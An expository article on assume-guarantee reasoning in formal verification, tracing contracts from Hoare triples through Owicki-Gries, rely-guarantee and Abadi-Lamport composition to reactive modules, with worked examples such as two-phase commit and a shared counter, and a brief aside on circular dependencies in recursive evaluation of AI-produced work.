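# Assume-guarantee reasoning and contracts: checking a system component by component

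## What it means to check a system one component at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers require. An engineer divides the system into components, which are parts that can be checked on their own, such as processes, functions or devices. For each component, the engineer writes down assumptions about its surroundings and a guarantee about how it behaves when those assumptions hold. The engineer then checks the component alone against its guarantee, and finally checks that the assumptions are true. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes the method as a central tool of model checking, the automatic search through every state that a model of a system can reach.

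### Why the whole is too big to check

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) gives a small example based on a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree either to carry out a transaction or to drop it. One component is the transaction manager, and the other consists of the resource managers, one at each database. A resource manager starts out working on the transaction and reports "prepared" once it is able to commit. When every resource manager has reported, the transaction manager may tell them all to commit; otherwise it tells them to abort. A resource manager that is still working may also abort without waiting for a message. The protocol must ensure consistency, which means that no database commits while another aborts.

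Each resource manager is in one of four conditions (working, prepared, committed, aborted). The transaction manager is in one of three (undecided, committed, aborted) and also keeps a list of the databases that have reported. With two databases, the resource managers have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, and the transaction manager has 3 × 4 = 12, because there are four possible lists. A checker that examines the whole system at once therefore faces up to 16 × 12 = 192 joint states, which a computer can handle easily. With ten databases, the same calculation gives about 3.2 billion. Many of those combinations can never occur, but the checker has to find out which ones.

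The number of joint states in a system is the product of the number of states in each component. Ten components with 100 states each have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states, and a machine that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. This problem is usually called state explosion. Taken separately, the ten components have only 1,000 states in all. The actual reduction is smaller, though still enormous, because each separate check must also allow for what the neighbouring components might do.

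Testing does not avoid this problem. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, points out that concurrent processes can take their steps in a vast number of different orders, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. A program that has run correctly for years can start to fail after a small hardware change causes its steps to occur in an order that never came up before. Lamport therefore calls a program correct only if every possible execution does what it should.

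### Behaviours and properties

A state assigns a value to every variable in the system. In one state, for example, the transaction manager is undecided, database A is prepared and database B is working. A behaviour is a sequence of states. In one behaviour of the protocol, A reports, then B reports, then A commits, then B commits, and after that nothing changes. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every behaviour as infinite by repeating the last state for ever if an execution stops.

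A property is a set of behaviours. Consistency, for instance, is the set of behaviours that never reach a state where one database has committed and another has aborted. A system satisfies a property when every behaviour it can produce is in the set.

Consistency is a safety property: it claims that something bad never happens. "Every database eventually commits or aborts" is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the difference exact by asking what a finite stretch of behaviour can settle:

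- P is a safety property if every behaviour outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Once one database has committed and another has aborted, consistency has failed for good, and the failure has a date.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that lies in P. However long the databases have dithered, they may still decide at the next step, so no finite record refutes the claim.

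Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. For an ordinary program, delivering the right answer means never stopping with a wrong one (safety) and eventually stopping (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Requiring a program to stop eventually sets no deadline, so a program that takes a billion years to finish still meets the requirement. Lamport grants this but still defends liveness proofs, because a program that never terminates certainly won't terminate soon enough, and because working out why a program must terminate helps an engineer judge how long it will take.

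### Assumptions, guarantees and contracts

The resource managers fail the consistency check if they are checked without any assumptions about their environment. They act on any message they receive, so if a faulty transaction manager sent A a commit message and B an abort message, A would commit and B would abort. Abadi and Lamport observe in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that no component works as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment; even a simple logic circuit gives meaningless output if an input wire carries a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1.

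The environment of a component is everything it interacts with, including the other components. For the resource managers, it is the transaction manager and the network. An assumption is a condition on the environment that we take as given when checking the component, and a guarantee is a property that the component should satisfy when the assumption holds. Together they form the component's contract. Dardik and Kang write ⟨α⟩ C ⟨γ⟩ for the claim that component C guarantees γ under assumption α.

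In a suitable contract for the resource managers, they assume that no commit message goes out until every database has reported "prepared", and that commit and abort messages never both go out for the same transaction. In return, they guarantee consistency. To check this, suppose that some database has committed. Then a commit message went out, so every database had already reported "prepared". None had aborted before reporting, because a database that has aborted cannot report. After reporting, a database can abort only if it receives an abort message, and the assumption rules this out. So no database has aborted.

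That argument uses a one-sentence assumption about the transaction manager and none of its internal details. This saves work when the assumption is much simpler than a full description of the neighbouring component that has to meet it, which Abadi and Lamport expect in realistic cases.

The engineer still has to discharge the assumption by showing that it follows from other components' guarantees or from facts about the outside world. Here it follows from the transaction manager's guarantee. The transaction manager sends a commit message only when its list of reports is complete, and once it has made a decision, it has no step that changes it, whatever the databases do. The simplified protocol also assumes a perfect network, which no component guarantees. In a real installation, messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all, so the engineer would have to justify the network assumption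 separately or use the full protocol, which allows for such faults.

A contract requires nothing of a component when its assumption fails. *A Logical View of Composition* states that a system's obligations "are void when the environment operates incorrectly". If a faulty transaction manager sends mixed messages and the databases end up disagreeing, the resource managers have still kept their contract. A contract is therefore useful only when its assumption holds. If the assumption can never hold, the contract is vacuous, meaning that any component satisfies it.

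Dardik and Kang prove their contracts with inductive invariants, because enumerating states isn't enough when the number of databases has no fixed limit. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the desired property. For a large system, such statements become long and hard to find, because every step of every component has to preserve them. A local invariant has to stay true only through the steps of its own component, under that component's assumption. In their theory, the local invariants joined together form an invariant for the whole system. They tried this on two-phase commit and on an industrial protocol that runs at MongoDB, a database company. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol, but they found one semi-automatically, with people helping, by working component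 by component. Two case studies are modest evidence about speed, but the MongoDB result shows that splitting a system can make a proof feasible.

### Three rules for putting the checks together

Drawing a conclusion about the whole system from local checks requires a rule. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, sets out the three main forms of such a rule. Let s1 and s2 be two systems and p1 and p2 two properties, all represented as sets of behaviours. Then s1 ≤ p1 means that s1 satisfies p1, that is, every behaviour in s1 is also in p1. The symbol ∧ denotes the intersection of two sets. So s1 ∧ s2 represents the two systems running together, p1 ∧ p2 requires both properties to hold, and p1 ∧ s2 is the second system restricted to behaviours in which p1 holds. All three rules have the same conclusion, s1 ∧ s2 ≤ p1 ∧ p2, which means that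 the combined system has both properties.

| Rule | Check on s1 | Check on s2 |
|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | s1 ≤ p1 | s2 ≤ p2 |
| One assumption | s1 ≤ p1 | p1 ∧ s2 ≤ p2 |
| Circular | p2 ∧ s1 ≤ p1 | p1 ∧ s2 ≤ p2 |

The rule with no assumptions suits components that satisfy their properties in any environment. Any behaviour of the combined system is a behaviour of s1, so it has p1, and a behaviour of s2, so it has p2.

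The commit protocol needs the rule with one assumption. Here s1 is the transaction manager, p1 is the property that its messages are orderly, s2 is the resource managers, and p2 is consistency. Any behaviour of the combined system is a behaviour of s1, so it has p1. It is also a behaviour of s2, and the second check shows that every behaviour of s2 in which p1 holds also has p2. The argument establishes p1 before using it to derive p2.

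Some systems offer no such starting point. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) describes two devices wired to each other. The first guarantees that it never sends a 1, assuming that it never receives a 2. The second guarantees that it never sends a 2, assuming that it never receives a 1. Each device assumes what the other guarantees. Using the circular rule, an engineer would check each device under its own assumption and conclude that the first never sends a 1 and the second never sends a 2.

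A rule is sound if it never yields a false conclusion from true premises. The short arguments above show that the rules with no assumptions and with one assumption are sound. The circular rule as stated in the table is unsound, which Maier proves in one line. Let both systems be the system that allows every behaviour, which Maier writes as 1, and let p1 and p2 be the same property p, where p is any property that some behaviour lacks. Both checks become p ∧ 1 ≤ p. Since p ∧ 1 is just p, this means that every behaviour with property p has property p, which is true. The conclusion becomes 1 ≤ p, which means that every behaviour has property p. This is false because some behaviour lacks p.

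For example, suppose p is "the tank never overflows" and neither of two components has any control over the tank. If we check each component for p while assuming p, both checks pass because the assumption is the same as the conclusion, but the tank may still overflow. Similarly, if two witnesses each say "if you are right, I am right", both statements are true when both witnesses are right and also when both are wrong, so they don't establish that either witness is right.

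Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* gives a second counterexample, which shows that the trouble extends beyond components that do nothing. Let p1 and p2 both be "false", the property that no behaviour has. Any check that assumes "false" succeeds, because there is no behaviour to examine, so both premises hold for any two components. The rule then implies that every behaviour of the combined system satisfies "false". From this, Lamport notes, one can deduce that the program satisfies any property.

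The two wired devices show why people still want to use circular reasoning, which can be made sound by adding side conditions that must hold before a rule may be used. Side conditions also affect whether a rule is complete, meaning that it can be applied whenever its conclusion is true. Maier's version of completeness requires the side condition to hold whenever the premises and the conclusion both hold. A circular rule with the side condition "the combined system has both properties" is sound and complete but useless, because checking that condition means examining the combined system, which the rule was meant to avoid. Maier's example of an incomplete rule uses a setting with only four properties, and its side condition requires that neither p1 nor p2 imply the other. This blocks every false conclusion, but it also forbids using the rule when p1 and p2 are both trivially true and nothing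 could go wrong. An engineer may be unable to prove something true with an incomplete rule, but could prove something false with an unsound one.

### Judging AI work in parts

The same question arises when people judge work that AI systems produce. A person cannot directly judge a very long piece of work, such as a program of several hundred thousand lines, so AI-assisted evaluators judge its parts. An evaluation tree is a large judgment split into subtasks, which are split again where necessary. Each result passes upward until a person at the top receives an answer. Researchers have proposed several forms of this recursive evaluation since 2018. Suppose the judgment is whether the program keeps its users' data private. One evaluator examines the login code and assumes that the encryption code protects the keys. Another examines the encryption code and assumes that the login code gives keys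 only to the right users. Both evaluators may answer their subtasks correctly, and the person at the top sees two approvals. Whether those approvals establish that the data are private depends on what each evaluator assumed and whether anyone discharged the assumptions. Here each verdict depends on the other, as in the circular rule.

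## 1969 to 1985: from proofs about whole programs to promises between processes

This kind of mutual dependence became a practical problem for program proofs when programmers began to run processes concurrently. In a sequential program, one part waits while another works, so simpler contracts are enough.

### Contracts for parts that take turns

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), described what a piece of a program does by putting one assertion before it and one after it. This is now usually written {P} S {Q} and called a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P (the assumption) is true when program S starts, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q (the guarantee) is true at the end.

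Hoare's main example divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. The equation is true at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it because r loses one y while q gains one. The second condition, r < y, is true when the loop stops because the loop continues as long as r is at least y. The triple has no precondition, so it applies even when y is 0. The loop then subtracts zero forever, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish.

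A programmer who wants to turn 200 minutes into hours and minutes can call this routine with x = 200 and y = 60. The postcondition gives 200 = r + 60q with r < 60, so q = 3 and r = 20. The programmer doesn't need to know that the routine works by subtraction. Hoare pointed out that the proof of a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it. He also noted that a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same specification. He returned to the subject in *Procedures and Parameters* (1971). Software engineers later based design by contract on preconditions and postconditions.

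The specification is enough here because the caller waits while the subroutine runs and nothing else accesses the variables, so only the states at the start and end of the call matter. Hoare listed parallel execution among the features his 1969 rules did not cover, but he expected no great difficulty with it as long as the programming language stayed simple.

### What a second process does to a proof

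Lecture slides by Data61, an Australian research group, contain a small example of the difficulty. One process copies x into y and then adds 1 to x. If x starts at 0 and the process runs alone, it ends with x = 1 and y = 0. Now let another process set x to 4. If it does so before the copying, the result is x = 5 and y = 4. If it does so between the two steps, the result is x = 5 and y = 0, and if afterwards, x = 4 and y = 0. None of these is the result the programmer proved, x = 1 and y = 0. An assertion such as "x is 0" may be true when a process reaches it and false by the time the process takes its next step.

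Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, kept Hoare's proofs and added a test for interference. The prover first treats each process as if it ran alone, and writes an assertion before each of its statements and another at its end. The prover then takes every action T of one process and every assertion A in the other process's proof, and shows that

{A and pre(T)} T {A}

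where pre(T) is the assertion that stands before T. In words, if A is true and T is about to run, A is still true afterwards. If every such check succeeds, in both directions, the two proofs are interference-free, and both postconditions hold when both processes have finished.

In their smallest example, x starts at 0, process S1 adds 1 to it, and process S2 adds 2. Each process has one action and two assertions, so the test has four checks.

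| Assertion to preserve | Action of the other process | Value of x before the action | Value of x after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before S1: x is 0 or 2 | S2 adds 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After S1: x is 1 or 3 | S2 adds 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Before S2: x is 0 or 1 | S1 adds 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After S2: x is 2 or 3 | S1 adds 1 | 2 | 3 |

The third column has a single value in each row because the assertion and the precondition of the action must both be true. For instance, "x is 0 or 2" and "x is 0 or 1" leave only 0. All four checks succeed. At the end, "x is 1 or 3" and "x is 2 or 3" are both true, so x is 3.

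For S1 alone, the natural assertion before the addition is "x is 0", but S2 can make it false. Owicki and Gries weakened it to "x is 0 or 2". A check may therefore fail only because the proof needs adjusting, even though the program is correct.

The example treats each addition as one indivisible step. If S1 instead read x and wrote back the new value in two separate steps, S2 could act in between. S1 would read 0, S2 would raise x to 2, and S1 would then overwrite the 2 with 1. On modern hardware, different processors may also see changes to memory in different orders. Lahav and Vafeiadis, in *Owicki-Gries Reasoning for Weak Memory Models* (2015), proved that the original test is unsound under such conditions. They strengthened it to restore soundness for part of the C11 memory model, which sets the rules for shared memory in a version of the C programming language.

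### Why the test is not compositional

Suppose ten processes each perform 100 actions in a fixed order. Each proof has 101 assertions. There are 90 ordered pairs of processes, and each pair needs 100 × 101 checks, for a total of 909,000. That is far fewer than the number of joint states, and most of the checks are trivial because the action doesn't change any variable in the assertion.

The larger problem is that the Owicki-Gries test compares the assertions in one process's proof with the actions in another's code, so nobody can run it until both programs and both proofs are written. Changing one line of a process means comparing that line again with every assertion in the other processes' proofs. Hoare's subroutines could be swapped freely if they met the same specification, but under the Owicki-Gries test, a replacement process that meets the same precondition and postcondition may still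 invalidate another process's proof through its intermediate steps.

Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), considered this unacceptable for developing software. A team could finish its component, build other work on it, and learn only from a final test that it had relied on a false assumption. Jones wanted developers to settle such questions at each stage of a design before starting the next. His objection is weaker for checking a small existing program, the case Owicki and Gries treated.

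### Misra and Chandy's rule for messages

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy studied processes that communicate only through messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions and derived the properties of the network from these pairs alone.

*Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (Jonsson and Tsay, 1995) restates the precise meaning of an assumption-guarantee pair. The guarantee must hold at the start. At every later step of a run, if the assumption has held through the previous step, the guarantee must have held through the current one. A process therefore has to keep its guarantee for one step longer than its environment keeps the assumption.

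That extra step deals with the two wired devices described earlier, each of which promises never to send a certain number as long as the other keeps its promise. Under an ordinary "if", both devices could send their forbidden messages at once without breaking their contracts, because each device's assumption would then be false. Under Misra and Chandy's reading, both would have broken their contracts, because neither had received anything forbidden before it sent its own message. If the first k messages in a run are all permitted, the sender of message k + 1 has received nothing forbidden, so that message is permitted too. No messages have been sent at the start, so by induction neither device ever sends a forbidden one.

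Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, used this induction on the number of messages only for safety properties. For liveness they used techniques like those for proving that a sequential program terminates. Widom, Gries and Schneider (1986), in *Completeness and Incompleteness of Trace-Based Network Proof Systems*, note that most proof systems based on records of messages are incomplete, and that the extensions that make them complete are generally complicated.

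### Jones's rule for shared memory

Processes that share memory can change each other's variables without sending messages. In work published from 1981 onward, Jones added two conditions to each process's specification. Both compare the states before and after a change, where x is a variable's value before the change and x′ is its value after.

- The rely condition describes the changes that other processes may make. A process might rely on x′ = x, meaning that nobody else changes x, or on x′ ≤ x, meaning that nobody else increases it.
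- The guarantee condition describes the changes that the process itself may make.

Jones requires both conditions to allow the state to stay the same. If a condition allows each change in a series, it must also allow the whole series as a single change. Jones requires this because other processes may take no steps, or many, between two steps of the process in question.

Jones uses the same example as Owicki and Gries, a program that searches a list for the first suitable entry. One process looks at the even positions and another at the odd ones. Each records the position of the earliest match it has found, and stops when it has passed the lower of the two recorded positions. Owicki and Gries show that the odd process cannot interfere with the even one by inspecting its assignments, which only lower its recorded position. Jones makes this part of the specification, which states that the even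 process relies on the odd process's recorded position never rising. A programmer can then rewrite the odd process as long as that position never rises and the other conditions hold.

Jones's 2016 lecture slides, *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, put the rule for running two processes in parallel into a compact form. The notation {P, R} S {G, Q} means the following. Suppose S starts in a state that satisfies P, and every step of its environment satisfies R. Then every step of S satisfies G, and if S finishes, Q holds between its first and last states. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and || for running in parallel, the rule is:

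- **Premise for S1:** {P, R ∨ G2} S1 {G1, Q1}
- **Premise for S2:** {P, R ∨ G1} S2 {G2, Q2}
- **Conclusion:** {P, R} S1 || S2 {G1 ∨ G2, Q1 ∧ Q2 ∧ (R ∨ G1 ∨ G2)*}

The premise for S1 concerns S1 alone. The environment of S1 consists of S2 and everything outside the pair, so S1 must tolerate outside steps, which satisfy R, and steps of S2, which satisfy G2. Every step of S1 must satisfy G1, and Q1 must hold when S1 finishes. The premise for S2 is the same with the roles exchanged. In the conclusion, the pair relies only on R, because each process's guarantee meets the other's assumption about it. Any step of the pair comes from S1 or S2, so it satisfies G1 or G2. When both have finished, Q1 and Q2 hold. The starred term adds that the whole change from first state to last results from some number of steps, each satisfying R, G1 or G2.

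To check a premise, the prover shows that each assertion in the process's proof remains true under every change the process's rely condition allows, and that each action keeps the guarantee. In the example with ten processes, each process has 101 assertions and 100 actions to check, which makes 2,010 checks. Another 90 show that each process's guarantee meets every other process's rely condition. The total is 2,100 checks instead of 909,000, and someone who has seen only a process and its contract can do the 201 checks for that process.

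Jones pointed out that the method covered a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock, in which processes wait for one another for ever. Its soundness also depends on exactly how a run is defined. De Boer, Hannemann and de Roever (1999) examined a natural-looking interpretation in which a run records only the process's own steps, with gaps where the environment acts. If the gaps satisfy the rely condition, the steps must satisfy the guarantee. Under that interpretation, the parallel rule yields false conclusions.

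### A shared counter

Let x start at 0, and let S1 and S2 each add 1 to it in a single indivisible step. Nothing else changes x. Each process relies on the other never to decrease x and guarantees that it never will either, so G1 and G2 are both x′ ≥ x.

Before S1 acts, x ≥ 0, and this remains true if S2 increases x. After S1 adds 1, x ≥ 1, and this also remains true if S2 increases x. The proof for S2 is identical. Both processes satisfy their guarantees because adding 1 never decreases x, and the rule gives x ≥ 1 at the end.

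The final value is 2, but these contracts cannot establish it. Both postconditions are x ≥ 1, so together they imply only x ≥ 1. A cleverer proof would not help, because other processes satisfy the same contract and leave x at different values. For example, a process could set x to 1 if x is 0, and otherwise do nothing. It satisfies the contract because it never decreases x and ends with x ≥ 1, but two such processes leave x at 1. Two processes that each add 50 also satisfy the contract, and leave x at 100.

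The missing information is how much each process has contributed. Owicki and Gries supply information of this kind with auxiliary variables, which exist only for the sake of the proof. Let c1 and c2 start at 0. In the same indivisible step in which S1 adds 1 to x, it sets c1 to 1, and S2 does likewise with c2. The new contracts are:

- **S1** relies on other processes to leave c1 alone and to preserve the equation x = c1 + c2. It guarantees to leave c2 alone and to preserve the equation.
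- **S2** relies on other processes to leave c2 alone and to preserve the equation. It guarantees to leave c1 alone and to preserve the equation.

The equation x = c1 + c2 is true at the start, when all three variables are 0. S1 adds 1 to both sides, so the equation is still true afterwards, and c1 is 1. No other process may change c1, so S1's postcondition can be "c1 = 1 and x = c1 + c2". Similarly, S2's postcondition can be "c2 = 1 and x = c1 + c2". Together these give x = 2. The program never uses c1 or c2 to decide anything or to calculate x, so the prover can delete them, and the result holds for the original program.

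The auxiliary variables record which processes have already acted. *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control*, by Lamport, argues for a more direct solution, in which the assertions about one process refer explicitly to where another process is in its code. With either method, proving x = 2 requires information about the other process's progress that "x never decreases" does not contain.

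An interface can thus be true, and every component can respect it, even though it is too weak to prove what someone wants. Jones's 1983 paper gives an example where the omission is deliberate. A program stores groups of equivalent items as trees, and a background process shortens the trees to speed up searches. The process's contract forbids it to alter the groups but does not require it to shorten anything. Jones observes that a process that changes nothing would satisfy the contract, and that such a specification needs a comment about performance to prevent misunderstanding.

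Contracts can also be stronger than necessary. The stronger contracts for the counter require each process to respect a record of the other's work, an unnecessary burden for anyone who needs only x ≥ 1. In the 2016 slides, Jones suggests that the limited expressive power of rely conditions might be an advantage, because more powerful descriptions can make proofs intractable.

### Pnueli's formulation

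Rely and guarantee conditions describe single changes, so they cannot express a promise such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Temporal logic can, because its formulas describe whole behaviours, using operators for "always" and "eventually". Jonsson and Tsay credit Barringer and Kuiper with the first assume-guarantee specifications in temporal logic. The best-known formulation comes from Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984, printed in 1985). Pnueli writes ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩ to mean that whenever component M is part of a system whose behaviour satisfies the assumption φ, that behaviour also satisfies the guarantee ψ.

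The rule with one assumption, used for the commit protocol, applies when M1 guarantees φ unconditionally and M2 needs φ to guarantee ψ. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that it closely resembles Hoare's rule for two program statements in sequence, where the postcondition of the first statement is the precondition of the second. The components run at the same time, but the proof deals with them in order, with φ in place of the assertion between the two statements. Finding a suitable φ can be difficult.

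The order disappears when M1 also needs ψ. Suppose a client promises to eventually send a request if the server eventually opens a connection, and the server promises to eventually open a connection if the client eventually sends a request. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Misra and Chandy's induction doesn't help, because a promise that something will eventually happen is never broken at any particular step. Yet the wired devices also depend on each other, and their guarantees do hold. Pnueli's notation can express both cases, but it left open when components may rely on each other's guarantees.

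## 1985 to 1999: when components may rely on each other in a circle

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses two tiny processes to show that some circles of contracts are harmless and others are not. Processes C and D control the variables c and d, respectively, and both variables start at 0. C repeatedly copies d into c, while D copies c into d.

Suppose C guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0. C satisfies this contract because it then copies only 0s. D satisfies the same contract with c and d swapped, for the same reason. When the two processes run together, both variables stay at 0, as one would expect from the contracts.

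Now suppose C guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually equals 1. C satisfies this contract too, because if d becomes 1 and stays there, the next copy sets c to 1. D again satisfies the same contract with c and d swapped. But when the two processes run together, neither ever sets its variable to 1, so both guarantees fail.

The two cases have the same processes and the same dependence between contracts, but the properties differ. "c is always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. "c eventually equals 1" is a liveness property. In *Conjoining Specifications*, which uses the same pair of examples, Abadi and Lamport call violations of the liveness property "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

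### The first failure

The result for "always 0" follows from the contracts alone. Suppose that at least one of the two guarantees fails in some run. Each failure happens at a particular state, so there is an earliest one. Say that c stops being 0 at state k, and that neither guarantee failed before then. Since d was 0 in every state before k, C's assumption had held up to that point, and C's contract forbids it to violate its guarantee at k. The same reasoning applies if D fails first, so neither guarantee ever fails. It also works for a thousand components, because the first one to fail would violate its guarantee when its assumption had held in every earlier state.

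This argument works only if each guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption, as in Misra and Chandy's contracts. Otherwise c and d could both become 1 in state k, and both processes would have an excuse. Abadi and Lamport turned the extra step into an operator that applies to any two properties. Their symbol is an arrow with a plus sign above it, or E +→ M in plain type, and it means two things:

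- If the whole run satisfies E, it also satisfies M.
- For every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1 states.

A property holds for the first n states if those states have some continuation that satisfies it. When n is 0 there are no states yet, so E holds trivially and M must hold in the initial state. Neither process can therefore wait for the other to meet its guarantee first.

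Abadi and Lamport had earlier written contracts as the ordinary implication "E implies M". They later explained that this implication permits runs in which the component violates its guarantee before the environment violates the assumption. A component does not control its environment, so it could rely on such a run only by predicting that the environment would violate the assumption. Abadi and Lamport concluded that the stronger form, which excludes these runs, makes components no harder to build, and they preferred it because it leads to simpler rules.

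The argument also has a version in pure logic. In ordinary logic, "M1 implies M2" and "M2 implies M1" together prove neither M1 nor M2. *A Logical View of Composition* deals only with safety properties and uses intuitionistic logic, in which implication has a stricter meaning. There the two implications prove both M1 and M2, under a condition that ensures M1 and M2 specify separate processes.

### The composition theorem

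A real system may have many components, and it may itself depend on an environment. The composition theorem in *Conjoining Specifications* covers this general case. Suppose that n components satisfy the contracts E1 +→ M1, E2 +→ M2 and so on up to En +→ Mn, and that an engineer wants to show that the whole system satisfies E +→ M. Let safe(F) stand for the safety part of a property F, which is the strongest safety property that F implies. A run satisfies safe(F) if every finite beginning of the run has some continuation that satisfies F. The engineer has to prove three things:

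1. safe(E) ∧ safe(M1) ∧ … ∧ safe(Mn) implies each of the assumptions E1 to En.
2. safe(M1) ∧ … ∧ safe(Mn) implies safe(E) +→ safe(M).
3. E ∧ M1 ∧ … ∧ Mn implies M.

The reasoning is circular in condition 1, where the engineer discharges each assumption by deriving it from all the guarantees, including those that depend on that assumption. None of the three conditions includes details of how any component works.

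The two copying processes meet these conditions. They have no outside environment, so E is "true". The property "c is always 0" is its own safety part, and so condition 1 requires that if c and d are both always 0, then d is always 0 and c is always 0, which is obviously true. Conditions 2 and 3 hold just as clearly, because M is the two guarantees taken together.

Condition 1 fails for "eventually equals 1". Any finite beginning of a run can continue to a state in which c is 1, so the safety part of "c eventually equals 1" excludes no runs. The engineer would have to derive "d eventually equals 1" from a property that every run satisfies.

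In practice, the assumptions must be safety properties. A contract can still guarantee liveness if the engineer writes the liveness requirement on the environment into the guarantee as a condition, as in "if the receiver keeps acknowledging messages, the sender keeps sending them". Condition 3 combines such guarantees by ordinary logic, so if each component in a circle is guaranteed to act if the next one does, it does not follow that any of them will act.

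Abadi and Lamport applied the theorem to two queues in series, each with room for N values. A sender passes a value over a channel, then waits for an acknowledgement before sending another. The first queue relies on the second to acknowledge only when there is something to acknowledge, and the second relies on the first to wait. They used the theorem to show that the two queues together behave like a single queue with room for 2N + 1 values, the extra one being the value in transit between them.

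For contracts that describe one change at a time, the proof needed the extra condition that no two components change their outputs in the same step. Suppose the first queue sends a value in the same step in which the receiver at the far end acknowledges one. Both actions are allowed, but the second queue's contract assumes that its inputs change one at a time. Once that assumption is broken, the second queue may output anything.

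A companion theorem applies when engineers start with a simple design and fill in the details of each component separately. Abadi and Lamport's example computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In the detailed version, the first process copies b into a temporary variable and later subtracts the copy from a. If b changed from 4 to 3 after the copying, the process would still subtract 4. The detailed process matches the simple one only if b never changes while a is larger, and the other process needs to assume that a never changes while b is larger.

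Each process meets the other's assumption, because it changes its own number only when that number is the larger. The theorem lets the engineer check this on the simple design, without examining the two detailed programs together. The benefit is small for a program of this size. By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had used their composition theorem only on toy examples, and the companion theorem had one substantial application, a multiplier circuit built from four multipliers of half the width, which may themselves be built the same way.

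### Components that respond in the same instant

A component that needs time to respond can easily keep its guarantee one step longer than its assumption holds. But hardware designers often treat a logic gate as responding at once, within the same clock cycle. Suppose that at every instant component X keeps x equal to y, and component Y keeps y equal to x. Then X guarantees that x is always 0 if y is always 0, and Y guarantees that y is always 0 if x is always 0.

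Both local checks pass. If y is 0, then x = y makes x equal to 0, and the check on Y works the same way. But together the two components require only that x and y be equal, so x = y = 1 is allowed as well as x = y = 0. Both guarantees are safety properties, so restricting the circular rule to safety properties does not make it sound.

Suppose that x and y both become 1 in state k. X's assumption and guarantee then both hold through state k − 1 and fail in state k. X satisfies the contract as an ordinary implication but not in the +→ form, which requires the guarantee to hold one step longer than the assumption. Abadi and Lamport's argument that the two forms are equivalent does not cover such a component, because X can fail at the same moment as its environment without predicting the environment's failure.

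A single delay in the loop fixes the problem. Suppose X copies the value that y had one cycle earlier, while Y still copies x within the same cycle. If both variables start at 0, they stay at 0, because in each cycle x takes the old value of y and y takes the new value of x.

### Reactive modules

*Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) presents a language for modelling hardware and software together. This requires instant responses, so the language allows them, but it rules out loops of them.

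A system in this language runs in rounds. Each round has several subrounds, and each variable gets its new value in exactly one of them. A component can use the value a variable had at the start of the round or wait for the new one. If x waits for the new value of y, then y must get that value in an earlier subround. Engineers may combine components only if these waits do not form a cycle, so they cannot combine X and Y, because x and y wait for each other.

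The order applies to variables, so two components can still respond to each other within a round. In Alur and Henzinger's example of a message protocol, the receiver signals that it is ready, the sender reacts by transmitting, and the receiver responds by copying the message, all in one round. The two components depend on each other, but their signals have a definite order.

The language also does not allow a component to block, meaning that it must have at least one possible next move whatever values its inputs take. A component can therefore react to its neighbours' moves but not prevent them, and every finite run can continue.

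With these two restrictions, a circular rule is sound. Let P1 and P2 be detailed components, and let Q1 and Q2 be simpler descriptions of what they should do. The symbols || and ≤ mean what they did before, except that ≤ now compares only behaviour that is visible from outside. Leaving aside some bookkeeping about which variables are visible, the rule is:

- **Check on P1:** P1 || Q2 ≤ Q1
- **Check on P2:** Q1 || P2 ≤ Q2
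- **Conclusion:** P1 || P2 ≤ Q1 || Q2

Each check replaces one component with a simpler description of it, so the computer never has to search the joint states of P1 and P2, which are usually the most numerous.

Alur and Henzinger's proof resembles the first-failure argument but advances one subround at a time. Suppose a run of P1 || P2 has agreed with both Q1 and Q2 so far, and P1 moves in the next subround. Q2 does not control P1's variables and cannot block P1, so the run still agrees with Q2 after the move. It is therefore a possible run of P1 || Q2, and the check on P1 shows that it also agrees with Q1. If P2 moves, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged. If the outside environment moves, neither Q1 nor Q2 can rule out the move. By induction, the whole run agrees with both descriptions.

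The ban on blocking also rules out the earlier counterexample to the unrestricted rule, in which neither component controls the tank. In Alur and Henzinger's language, a component that does not control the tank cannot have the description "the tank never overflows". Only one component can control any given variable, so at most one description can restrict the tank's level, and the check of the component that controls the tank must show that it satisfies this restriction.

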